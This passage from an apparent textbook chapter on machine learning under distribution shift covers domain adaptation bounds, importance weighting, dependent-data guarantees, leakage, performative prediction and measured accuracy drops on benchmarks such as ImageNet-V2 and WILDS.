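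We can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. If the best classifier of the required form is right with probability a, averaged over the two sources, the estimate of D is 2a − 1. This is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it separates the two sources perfectly. Finding the best classifier is intractable for most classes, and using a worse one gives too low an estimate. The allowance for sampling error is also large. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the published formula adds 57 points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 6.9 with a million.

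The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single predictor h in H can reach. If it is large, no predictor in the class does well on both distributions, and the training data may lead the learner to the wrong one. To see where λ comes from, let h be the predictor that attains this minimum:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h) + Pr_Q(f ≠ h) ≤ R_Q(h) + Pr_P(f ≠ h) + D ≤ R_Q(h) + R_P(h) + R_P(f) + D

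The first step holds because whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. The second replaces Q with P, which adds at most D. The third holds because whenever f and h disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

Since λ includes a risk under Q, estimating it requires labels from Q. In all three digit-reader cases in the table above, the office sees the same inputs and D is 0.20, but λ is 0.29 under the covariate shift, 0.33 under the label shift and 0.50 under the concept shift. The resulting bounds, from 64% to 85%, are far above the true error rates.

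In applications, people often assume that λ is small. Some training methods are then designed to reduce D by learning an internal representation of the inputs in which P and Q look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that such a representation can discard information that the labels depend on, which causes an error that nobody can observe without test labels. In the extreme case, a network that maps every image to the same point has D = 0 but cannot tell any two images apart.

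A few labelled examples from Q help more directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues minimize α times the average loss on the examples from Q plus (1 − α) times the average loss on those from P. For any predictor, the same weighted sum of its risks under Q and P differs from its risk under Q by at most (1 − α)(D + λ). A larger α reduces this difference but makes the learner rely more on the few examples from Q, so the best α depends on how many examples come from each distribution. In experiments classifying product reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of α worked better than using either set of examples alone or weighting all examples equally.

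The bound is stated for the 0-1 loss. *Domain Adaptation*, a paper on learning bounds that builds on an earlier version of this work, extends the approach to other losses by introducing a "discrepancy distance".

### Small movements of many examples

Suppose an old camera records only even brightness values and a new one records only odd values. Each pixel may change by only one unit, but every image from the new camera has probability zero under P. The total variation distance is then 1 and B is infinite, so both elementary bounds are useless, even though people would see no difference between the images.

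The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) measures such a change by its size. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move examples drawn from P to turn them into examples drawn from Q. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use it to bound the excess risk of ERM. Write J_P and J_Q for the lowest risks in the class under P and Q. With high probability,

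R_Q(f̂) − J_Q ≤ L · W(P, Q) + (J_P − J_Q) + statistical error

The constant L is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. The first term comes from moving each example from its place under P to its place under Q, which changes its loss by at most L times the distance. The second term is the difference between the best achievable risks, and it can be negative if the new task is harder. The third is an ordinary iid bound that depends on the complexity of the class and shrinks as 1/√n. The proof requires a bounded loss and examples from a bounded region.

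The difference J_P − J_Q is at most L · W(P, Q), for the same reason as the first term. The excess risk is therefore at most 2L · W(P, Q) plus the statistical error, much like the result with total variation distance. The paper's introduction says that ERM "offers no protection" against a shift, but its bound implies a milder conclusion, since the loss grows at most linearly with the distance.

That linear growth can't be improved in general. In the paper's example, the learner chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and its loss on an example z is |1 − az|. If z is always 1 in training, ERM chooses a = 1, with no loss. If z is always 3 at test time, the loss is 2, although a = 1/3 would have made it zero. The distance between 1 and 3 is also 2, and L = 1, so the excess risk equals the bound. The two robust methods that Li and colleagues compare with ERM reduce the shift term, but add a penalty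 of their own.

The main difficulty is L. The 0-1 loss has no finite L, because an arbitrarily small movement across the boundary between two classes turns a correct prediction into an error. Smooth losses can have a finite L, but for a neural network it may be so large that even a small W(P, Q) gives a useless bound.

### Separating a change in the inputs from a change in the labels

A rise in risk can come from new inputs or from a new labelling rule, and it would help to know how much each contributes. An obvious measure of the change in labelling rule, called concept shift, is the average difference between the two rules on the same inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure is undefined if some inputs occur under only one distribution. For example, a training distribution with no night images has no labelling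 rule for them, so we would have to invent one, and we could make the measured concept shift larger or smaller by choosing a different rule.

Their solution is to compare labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They first find the cheapest way to move the inputs from P to those from Q, slightly modified so that there is only one answer. The average cost is the covariate shift, S_cov. This also matches each test input with training inputs, usually close ones, and the average difference between the label distributions at matched inputs is the concept shift, S_cpt. The bound is then

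R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + L₁ · S_cov + L₂ · S_cpt

where L₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the input and L₂ how fast it changes with the label.

The paper tests this on a public competition to predict the temperatures at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. A small network was trained on 60 enzyme families, and the bound was estimated for each of 120 others. For most families the bound was slightly above the measured error, and a large part of it came from concept shift, which the paper suggests is why thousands of competitors had struggled. On PACS, a collection of object pictures in different styles, the bound was looser but rose and fell with the error.

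L₁ is hard to calculate for large networks, so in the image experiments Chen and Xia measured the shift between internal representations and applied the bound to only the last layer. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution are far apart. Chen and Xia corrected for this by subtracting the distance between two halves of the same sample.

Estimating the concept shift requires labelled examples from the test distribution Q, and anyone who has those can measure the error rate on Q directly, without a bound. The method can help explain why a model fails, but it cannot give a guarantee before test labels are available.

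### Why more training data may not help

Any method needs some information about Q. Suppose that all training images were taken by day, half of the test images are taken at night, and there are two possible labels. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the correct labels of night images, which are all reversed from one world to the other.

The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learner produces the same predictor. On each night image, that predictor is wrong in exactly one world. Its two error rates on night images therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world it misclassifies at least half of them. Since half of the test images are night images, its error rate on the whole test set in that world is at least 25%. If the learner chooses at random, the same argument applies to its expected error rates.

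This argument holds for any number of training examples. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the learner fails because it has not yet seen enough of the inputs, but here even an infinite training set would contain no night images. A million unlabelled night images would not help either, because they look the same in both worlds. Yet each world has a perfect predictor, and its labelling rule is the same in training and use, so this is covariate shift.

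Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine which assumptions could rule out such cases for a learner with labelled data from P and only unlabelled data from Q. They consider three:

- The inputs have similar distributions under P and Q.
- Some predictor in the class has a low error rate under both.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

Without the first or without the second, the remaining two are not enough. The night images show what can go wrong without similar inputs.

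Similar inputs and covariate shift are insufficient even together, though this is less obvious. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the predictors split them at a threshold. The training data contain only odd numbers and the test data only even ones. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of each, so no pair of thresholds can detect the difference, and D is at most 0.002. Suppose also that odd numbers have the label +1 above 500 and −1 otherwise, and that the labels are reversed for even numbers. ERM finds a threshold that makes no training errors but is wrong on every test input. If the even numbers followed the same rule as the odd ones, the same threshold would make no test errors, and the learner cannot tell which rule they follow.

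Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the total number of examples required for adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under favourable assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect predictor for the test distribution. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, and the number of labelled ones is again governed by the VC dimension.

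The impossibility is strongest when the training data contain no examples from part of Q. In Poudel's version of the argument, the minimum excess risk does not depend on sample size if the training data contain no crisis periods, but it falls as labelled examples from a crisis become available. In the original night-image example, 2% of the training images were taken at night, so a learner with 10,000 examples has about 200 labelled night images, enough to tell the two worlds apart.

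### When ordinary ERM is still optimal

Under covariate shift, ERM may need no correction. Suppose the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter setting θ* gives the true probability of every label for every input. Suppose also that the loss is −ln p(y | x), so that ERM is maximum likelihood. For any single input x, no setting has a lower expected loss than θ*, because the expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that if θ* is best at every input, it is best on average under any distribution of inputs. It therefore minimizes the risk under both P and Q. Tian traces the first analysis to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

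This does not yet say how many examples the learner needs. Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that, for a large set of such problems, the excess risk of maximum likelihood under Q falls roughly as

Tr( I_Q I_P⁻¹ ) / n

Here I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how sensitive the model's label probabilities p(y | x) are to its parameters, averaged over inputs from P and Q respectively. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. It is larger if a parameter strongly affects the predicted labels of inputs from Q but has little effect on those of the training inputs. When fitting a line through the origin, for example, the trace is the average of x² under Q divided by the average of x² under P. If the test inputs are three times as large as the training inputs, the learner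 needs nine times as many examples for the same accuracy, but the excess risk still goes to zero.

The paper also proves a lower bound for every possible algorithm, and it matches the rate of maximum likelihood up to a constant. ERM can therefore be optimal, up to a constant, even when P and Q differ and the training data includes no examples from Q.

A similar result for the 0-1 loss follows from the density-ratio bound. If the labelling rule is fixed, the Bayes classifier is the same under P and Q, and no predictor can beat it on any input. Each input's contribution to the excess risk is therefore nonnegative, so the excess risk can grow by at most a factor of B. In the night-image example, an excess risk of 0.1 points under P would be at most 2.5 points under Q, provided the class contains the Bayes classifier.

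### Reweighting when the model is wrong

If no predictor in the class is right everywhere, ERM has to accept errors on some inputs to avoid errors on others, and P determines how much the errors on each input count. Suppose the class contains only two predictors for the day and night images.

| | Error by day | Error at night | Risk under P | Risk under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.8% | 60% | 2.0% | 30.4% |
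| Predictor B | 5% | 20% | 5.3% | 12.5% |

As the data from P grow, ERM becomes almost certain to choose A, even though A is the wrong choice. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) write in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* that maximum likelihood is known to lose its consistency under covariate shift, meaning that it no longer approaches the best answer as the data grow. That is true for misspecified models such as this one, but not for well-specified ones.

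The remedy is importance weighting. We multiply the loss on each training example by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs which are more common in use count for more. Under covariate shift,

E[ w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y) ] = R_Q(f), with (x, y) from P

because the factor P(x) in the expectation cancels the one in w(x). In the example, a night image has a weight of 0.50/0.02 = 25, and a daytime image one of 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51. The weighted training loss now estimates risk under Q, and a learner that minimizes it will choose B if it has enough data. The same weights turn an ordinary held-out set into an estimate of the error rate in use.

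The price is a noisier estimate. Among 10,000 training images, about 200 were taken at night, and those 200 carry half of the total weight. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 10,000² / (200 × 25² + 9,800 × 0.51²) ≈ 784

For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives the weighted average the same margin as a plain average over 784 images, which is 4.9 points at 95% confidence instead of 1.4. Ge and colleagues prove that if the model is well specified, unweighted maximum likelihood uses data more efficiently than the weighted version and needs no bound on the density ratio. They also prove that weighted maximum likelihood has a guarantee even for misspecified models, provided the ratio is bounded.

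In practice, the learner has to estimate the weights Q(x)/P(x) from unlabelled inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues estimate this ratio directly. Estimating P(x) and Q(x) separately and then dividing turns small errors in P(x) into large errors in the ratio wherever P(x) is close to zero.

Even accurate weights can give a wrong estimate if the covariate shift assumption fails. The office with the digit reader could reweight its old images so that those with a stroke get 65% of the total weight, and would estimate an error rate of 13.6%. That estimate is correct if the shift happened because the office has been sending images to another machine, but if the cause is the new handwriting, the true rate is 35%. Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove that reweighting can also lead to a worse choice of predictor. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the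 result in one and badly damages it in the other.

### Why the weights can stop working in large networks

Reweighting relies on the learner having to trade off errors on some training examples against errors on others. A large network often faces no such trade-off because it can fit every training example, so its training loss is low under any weighting.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks of several designs on several datasets, weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected predictions early in training, but the effect then faded. After enough passes through the data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

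A short calculation shows why. Let m be the margin by which the score of the correct label exceeds that of the other label. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w · exp(−m) = exp( −(m − ln w) )

A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 25, or about 3.2. This matters when the margins are around 5. But if the network separates the training data, gradient descent can lower the loss indefinitely by raising all the margins, and when they reach several hundred, a difference of 3.2 barely affects the boundary between the classes.

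Anything that keeps the margins small, such as early stopping or L2 regularization (a penalty on large network weights), preserves some of the effect of the importance weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored part of the effect, but they were uneasy because the influence of the importance weights then depends on a regularization setting that has nothing to do with P or Q. They also could not fully explain an interaction they found with batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals.

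Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proposed a theory of why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends towards when many solutions fit the data. The weights can still matter if training stops after a finite number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit in Xu, Ye and Ruan's error bound then depends on how the weights affect the margins and how well the weights balance P against Q.

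Reweighting the night images may therefore do little for a large network. If the network already classifies all 200 night images in its training set correctly but misclassifies 60% of new ones, the weighted training loss is close to zero, and minimizing it further will barely change the network. If more labelled night images were added, the network would misclassify some of them, and training could correct those errors.

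## What changes when the examples are not independent?

A hundred scans of one patient or a thousand digits from one clerk contain less information than the same number of independent examples, even if every example comes from P. A model that misreads one of the patient's scans will probably misread the others, so the usual margins of error are too narrow.

### How much a correlated sample is worth

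Suppose a team tests a model on n scans, m from each patient. The model's losses on two scans of the same patient have correlation ρ, and losses for different patients are independent. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each scan contributes its own variance σ² and m − 1 covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average loss is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the scans were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Statisticians call the extra factor due to dependence the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

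Suppose a dataset has 100 scans from each of 100 patients, and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the effective sample size is 10,000/50.5, or about 198. If the measured accuracy is 90%, its standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if all the scans were independent. More scans of the same patients would barely reduce this error, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5 = 200.

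The effective sample size depends on the correlation ρ between losses. If the model's errors come from random noise in each scan, ρ is close to zero and the 10,000 scans have an effective sample size of nearly 10,000, however similar they look.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups, such as passages, as the usual minimum for this correction. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

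### Guarantees for dependence that fades

Independence is sufficient to keep average losses close to their expected values, but it is not necessary. Some dependence even helps. If a team sets the proportions of 1s and 7s in a test set to their true values instead of leaving them to chance, the measured error rate usually becomes more precise.

Positive correlation does less harm if it fades with time. Suppose the digit reader's scanner is faulty. At each step it sends a new image from P with probability 0.1, and otherwise it repeats the previous one. Every image still has distribution P, but neighbouring images are usually identical. Over a hundred steps, the scanner almost certainly sends at least one new image, so images that far apart are nearly independent.

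A sequence is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it does not depend on when the stretch begins, so the examples are still identically distributed. The mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much knowledge of the past can change the probabilities of events at least k steps later. It is the total variation distance between the distributions of those later examples with and without that knowledge, averaged over possible pasts. If β(k) falls to zero as k grows, the sequence is β-mixing. For the faulty scanner, β(k) is at most 0.9^k.

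Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, proved the following theorem. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let the n = 2µa training examples come from a stationary β-mixing sequence. Choose a δ larger than 2(µ − 1)β(a), and write δ′ = δ − 2(µ − 1)β(a). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + C_µ + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2µ) )

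The term C_µ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its losses can match random noise. To define it, draw µ independent examples from P and give each a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then

C_µ = (2/µ) · E[ sup |Σ σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)| ], over all f in H

For two-class predictors with VC dimension d, it is of order √(d/µ).

The proof cuts the sequence into 2µ blocks of length a and sets every other block aside. The remaining µ blocks are separated by gaps of length a, so they are nearly independent. Replacing them with independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most (µ − 1)β(a), and the iid argument then applies with blocks in place of single examples. The same argument is applied to the blocks set aside, which doubles the failure probability. The bound holds for all predictors at once, and the same proof works for errors in the other direction, so ERM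 again has a small excess risk if µ is large enough.

The price is high. With 10,000 images from the faulty scanner and blocks of 100, µ is 50, and the last term alone is 19 points at 95% confidence. Yet the images are worth more than 50 independent ones. From a formula in Habib and Shihab (2026), *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, the effective sample size for a fixed predictor is 10,000/19, or about 526. (The scanner made about 1,000 separate draws, but they are worth less than that because some occupy much longer runs than others.)

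Habib and Shihab (October 2026) also show how to reuse any iid guarantee without a new proof. If we keep only every a-th example, leaving q examples, the guarantee holds for those q, and its failure probability rises by at most (q − 1)β(a). Keeping every hundredth image from the scanner leaves 100 images and adds less than 0.003 to the failure probability. For a fixed predictor, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 14 points. Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, use the same spacing and note that it yields twice as many usable examples as blocks do. In their simulated series of 200,000 observations, a spacing of 17 steps left 11,764 examples, compared with 5,882 blocks.

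These methods require a known limit on β, but β is often unknown and difficult to estimate from the data, as *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) points out. For a fixed predictor, Habib and Shihab avoid the need for this limit by cutting the stream into long batches and treating the average loss of each batch as one observation. They prove that the resulting margin is approximately valid for a certain type of Markov chain if the batches are much longer than the dependence lasts. On real sensor recordings of human activity, 95% confidence intervals computed under the assumption of independence contained the true value only 38% of the time, while intervals that allowed for unknown dependence contained it 95% of the time.

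There are also results for large neural networks trained by gradient descent. When β falls exponentially, the main lemma in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) in effect divides the sample size by (ln n)², which is about 85 for 10,000 examples.

For the squared error, ERM can sometimes learn as fast from dependent data as it would from iid data. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, observe that dividing the sample size by the block length k is right only in the worst case, when the sequence repeats every example k times. Often the inputs are correlated but the noise in the labels is not. Successive days have similar weather, for example, but a thermometer's errors may be independent from day to day, and such errors average out as fast as they do in iid data. For linear regression with d weights and noise of this kind,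 the excess risk falls in proportion to d/n, as it would with iid data, and the dependence affects only how large n must be before this rate applies. The general result requires that the class be convex or contain the true regression function, and that its functions satisfy a technical condition on their size. If the noise is correlated, the rate still depends on that correlation.

All these guarantees concern a new example that is independent of the training sequence. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) remarks that in time series applications, the average loss over the period after the training data can be a more natural measure. With the faulty scanner, the next image is probably a copy of the last training image, so the error rate over the next few steps may differ greatly from the risk under P. If the dependence never fades, as when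 all the scans come from one patient, the average loss approaches that patient's error rate as the number of scans grows, and this rate may differ from the risk under P.

### Related examples in the training and test sets

Correlation within a test set only makes the measured error rate less precise, but correlation between the training and test sets makes it too low.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, studied networks that diagnose Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from brain scans. A scan is three-dimensional, and many researchers cut it into flat slices and train on those. If they then shuffle the slices before splitting them, slices from the same person land in both sets. Yagis and colleagues trained the same networks with both kinds of split. Half of the people in each dataset were healthy, so guessing would give 50%. These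 are the test accuracies of ResNet-18:

| Data | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 48.1% | 96.1% |
| Random diagnoses, 200 people | 50.8% | 93.7% |

In the last row, the researchers assigned each person a diagnosis at random, so there was nothing medical to learn. The network could still score 93.7% by matching each slice to a person and outputting that person's label. This figure is a reasonable estimate of accuracy on further slices from the same 200 people, but it is useless for predicting accuracy on new patients.

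Yagis and colleagues found nine published studies with clear leakage of this kind, whose reported accuracies ranged from 90% to 99.9%. One of them had reported 96% on the Alzheimer's data in the first row; with a split by person, a similar network reached 66%. The networks in the experiment overfitted heavily, so better training might have narrowed the gap. The problem persists. According to *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review from August 2026, about 31% of the studies it covered used slices or patches of scans, and those that fed them to convolutional networks rarely reported splitting by person.

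### Choosing models with the test set

A test set can also gradually lose its independence from the models, as a team uses the test scores to decide what to build next. The 95% margin of 2.3 points assumes that all 1,000 models were finished before any were tested on the 10,000 images. It no longer holds here, and a calculation shows how badly it can fail.

If 1,000 predictors each assign one of two labels to every image by tossing a coin, their test scores will all be close to 50%. Reversing every predictor that scored below 50% raises their average accuracy on the test images to about 50.4%. A majority vote of all 1,000 combines these small advantages into an accuracy of about 60% on the test images, but it is still right only half the time on new images.

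The team built the vote from the test scores, and different scores could have led to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ votes. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 19 points, which is valid but too wide to be of much use.

Trying many settings and keeping those that score well on the test set has an effect similar to training on it, which few teams would do deliberately. Researchers usually avoid this by making such choices on a separate validation set and using the test set only once. They rarely take this care with public benchmarks, although experiments with ImageNet-V2 found little sign that years of reuse had distorted comparisons between models.

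### Predictions that change the data

Sometimes the predictor influences the outcomes on which people later judge it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results from using a predictor with parameters θ. The performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z from D(θ)

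A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data that results from its own deployment.

For example, suppose an agency announces a probability θ that a shop will run out of flour, and the announcement makes people stock up, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.4θ. The outcome is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome.

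The stable forecast is 1/6, because announcing 1/6 makes the probability of a shortage 1/6. Its performative risk is 0.139. The optimal forecast is zero, because it prevents panic buying and so lowers the risk to 0.10. But it is not stable, because shortages then occur 10% of the time, and on those data a forecast of 10% would have a lower loss, 0.09. If the agency keeps retraining on the new data, it will announce 10%, then 14%, then 15.6%, and so on towards 1/6.

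Repeated ERM thus leads to the stable forecast here, even if the data are iid within each round. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) gives general conditions for such convergence, including a smooth and strongly convex loss and data that do not respond too sharply to the predictor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable predictor is also nearly optimal in some cases, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can be far from optimal in others.

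The optimal predictor is also not always the one we would want. If people react more strongly, so that the probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.7θ, the performative risk is lowest at θ = 1, because outcomes that are almost certain are easy to predict. The agency would announce that a shortage is certain, and the announcement would raise the probability of a shortage to 90%.

### Submitting the same error again

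The faulty scanner repeats images regardless of how the model labels them, so in the long run the error rate is still the risk under P. An attacker who repeats a single misread input can push it far higher, and Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out how far. If the model has an error rate of r on ordinary inputs, it takes 1/r attempts on average to find an error. If every later submission repeats it, the error rate over N submissions is roughly

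(N − 1/r) / N

For a classifier with an average error rate r of 2% and N = 10,000 submissions, the error rate in use is 99.5%. To keep it to 5%, r would have to be about 0.01%. For any r above zero, the error rate in use approaches 100% as N grows, so a low average error rate does not limit it. Goodfellow presents this as a failure of independence, but the repeated submissions also no longer have distribution P.

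Randomizing the model's answers does not solve the problem if the model usually gets some input wrong. The seriousness of the threat depends on how easily someone can search for errors. Someone trying to fool face recognition at a guarded door risks arrest with each failed attempt, whereas someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts. Goodfellow suggests that models may have to keep changing after deployment so that attackers cannot keep reusing an error they have found, but he offers this as a research direction, not a tested defence.

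## How much accuracy do trained models lose on naturally shifted data?

The bounds for shifted data describe the worst case, which may be far from what happens in practice. To measure the actual drop in accuracy, researchers train models on data from P and test them on labelled data from a different Q. In most of these experiments, the shift arises because the test pictures were taken later, from another angle or with another camera, not because someone designed it to fool a model. Accuracy drops by anywhere from about three percentage points to more than forty.

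### Collecting ImageNet a second time

The ImageNet photographs come mostly from Flickr and cover 1,000 classes. For almost a decade, researchers compared their models on the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set, ImageNet-V2. The researchers collected candidate images uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and showed them to paid workers in grids of 48. The workers selected every image that contained a given class, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The researchers then drew ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

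Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test set | ImageNet-V2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the most accurate | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point of the lost accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the old scores, because they had benefited from the most tuning. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.11 points on the new one. Reusing the old test set had therefore not spoiled the comparison between models, but it could still have raised all the scores by the same amount, as Recht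 and colleagues concede. Ruling that out would take new images from exactly the original distribution, such as a part of the first collection that had been kept secret.

Recht and colleagues mainly suspected a difference between the distributions. By the total variation bound, a shift that lowers accuracy by 12 points must have a total variation distance of at least 0.12, even if people can hardly see a difference between the two sets. They also drew two other test sets from the same candidate images. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original, and when they took the most frequently selected images, it was 2.1 points above. Across the three test sets, the sampling rule alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, although all the images had correct labels.

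Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was slightly off. Some Flickr candidates happened to get generous workers, so their measured selection frequency was too high. When 40 workers judged each image again, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that after correcting for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remain.

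So most of the drop comes from images that are a little harder to recognize. The loss still matters, because a user's photographs may also be a little harder than the benchmark's. On CIFAR-10, where models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points in the same experiment, a small test with people found no significant difference between the old and new images that were hardest for models.

### Corrupted images, odd angles and unfamiliar places

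Larger shifts usually reduce accuracy more. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, to the ImageNet test images at five strengths. These corruptions are computer-generated, so they only imitate natural shifts, but they remain difficult for vision transformers, a newer network design. In *Later Is Better* (2026), three of these models, in versions that skip part of the computation to save time, averaged between 36% and 43% accuracy at the highest strength.

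For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home, with the position, room and viewpoint prescribed. A chair might have to lie on its back, for example, which is rare in pictures people upload. On the 113 of 313 object classes that are also in ImageNet, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points below their usual accuracy.

Camera traps produce a shift without any such instructions. Biologists fix these motion-triggered cameras in one place, so thousands of images share the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network on images from some locations, then tested it on new images from those locations and on images from elsewhere. The error rate was about 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the unfamiliar ones.

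WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Its camera-trap task, iWildCam, has 182 classes and uses images from 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The hospital task, Camelyon17, is to detect tumours in small patches of tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the data for training, one for tuning and one for testing. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes the colours and textures.

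| Test | What is new | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | noise, blur, weather, compression | accuracy | 76% | 39% |
| Beery and colleagues | camera locations | accuracy | 81% | 59% |
| iWildCam | cameras | accuracy | 76% | 72% |
| iWildCam | cameras | macro F1 | 47% | 31% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | accuracy | 93% | 70% |

On iWildCam, overall accuracy shows little of the drop in performance because it depends mostly on the common classes. Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into a score for each species, then averages the scores, so a rare cat species counts as much as a common deer species.

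An average over training runs can also be misleading. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on Camelyon17. Among those with 95% accuracy at the hospitals seen in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

### Why a low training loss can rest on the wrong features

ERM uses any feature that lowers the average loss under P, whatever connects that feature with the label. Suppose that the digit reader's scanner also records the colour of the form, and that in training 95% of the 7s and 5% of the 1s are on blue forms. The rule "7 if the form is blue" has a risk of 5%, compared with 15% for the rule based on the stroke. If colour and stroke are independent within each class, using both is no better than using colour alone, because colour is the stronger evidence whenever they disagree. The colour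 rule that ERM finds is therefore the Bayes classifier for these two features. But colour is a spurious feature, and in an office that uses blue and white forms at random, the colour rule has an error rate of 50%, while the stroke rule still has 15%.

A network that sees the whole image could do well in both offices by using the digit's shape. But once it has learned to use the colour, it classifies 95% of the training images correctly, so the training signal for learning shape comes mainly from the other 5%.

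Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but misclassified stars and moons that had swapped corners, because it had learned their positions.

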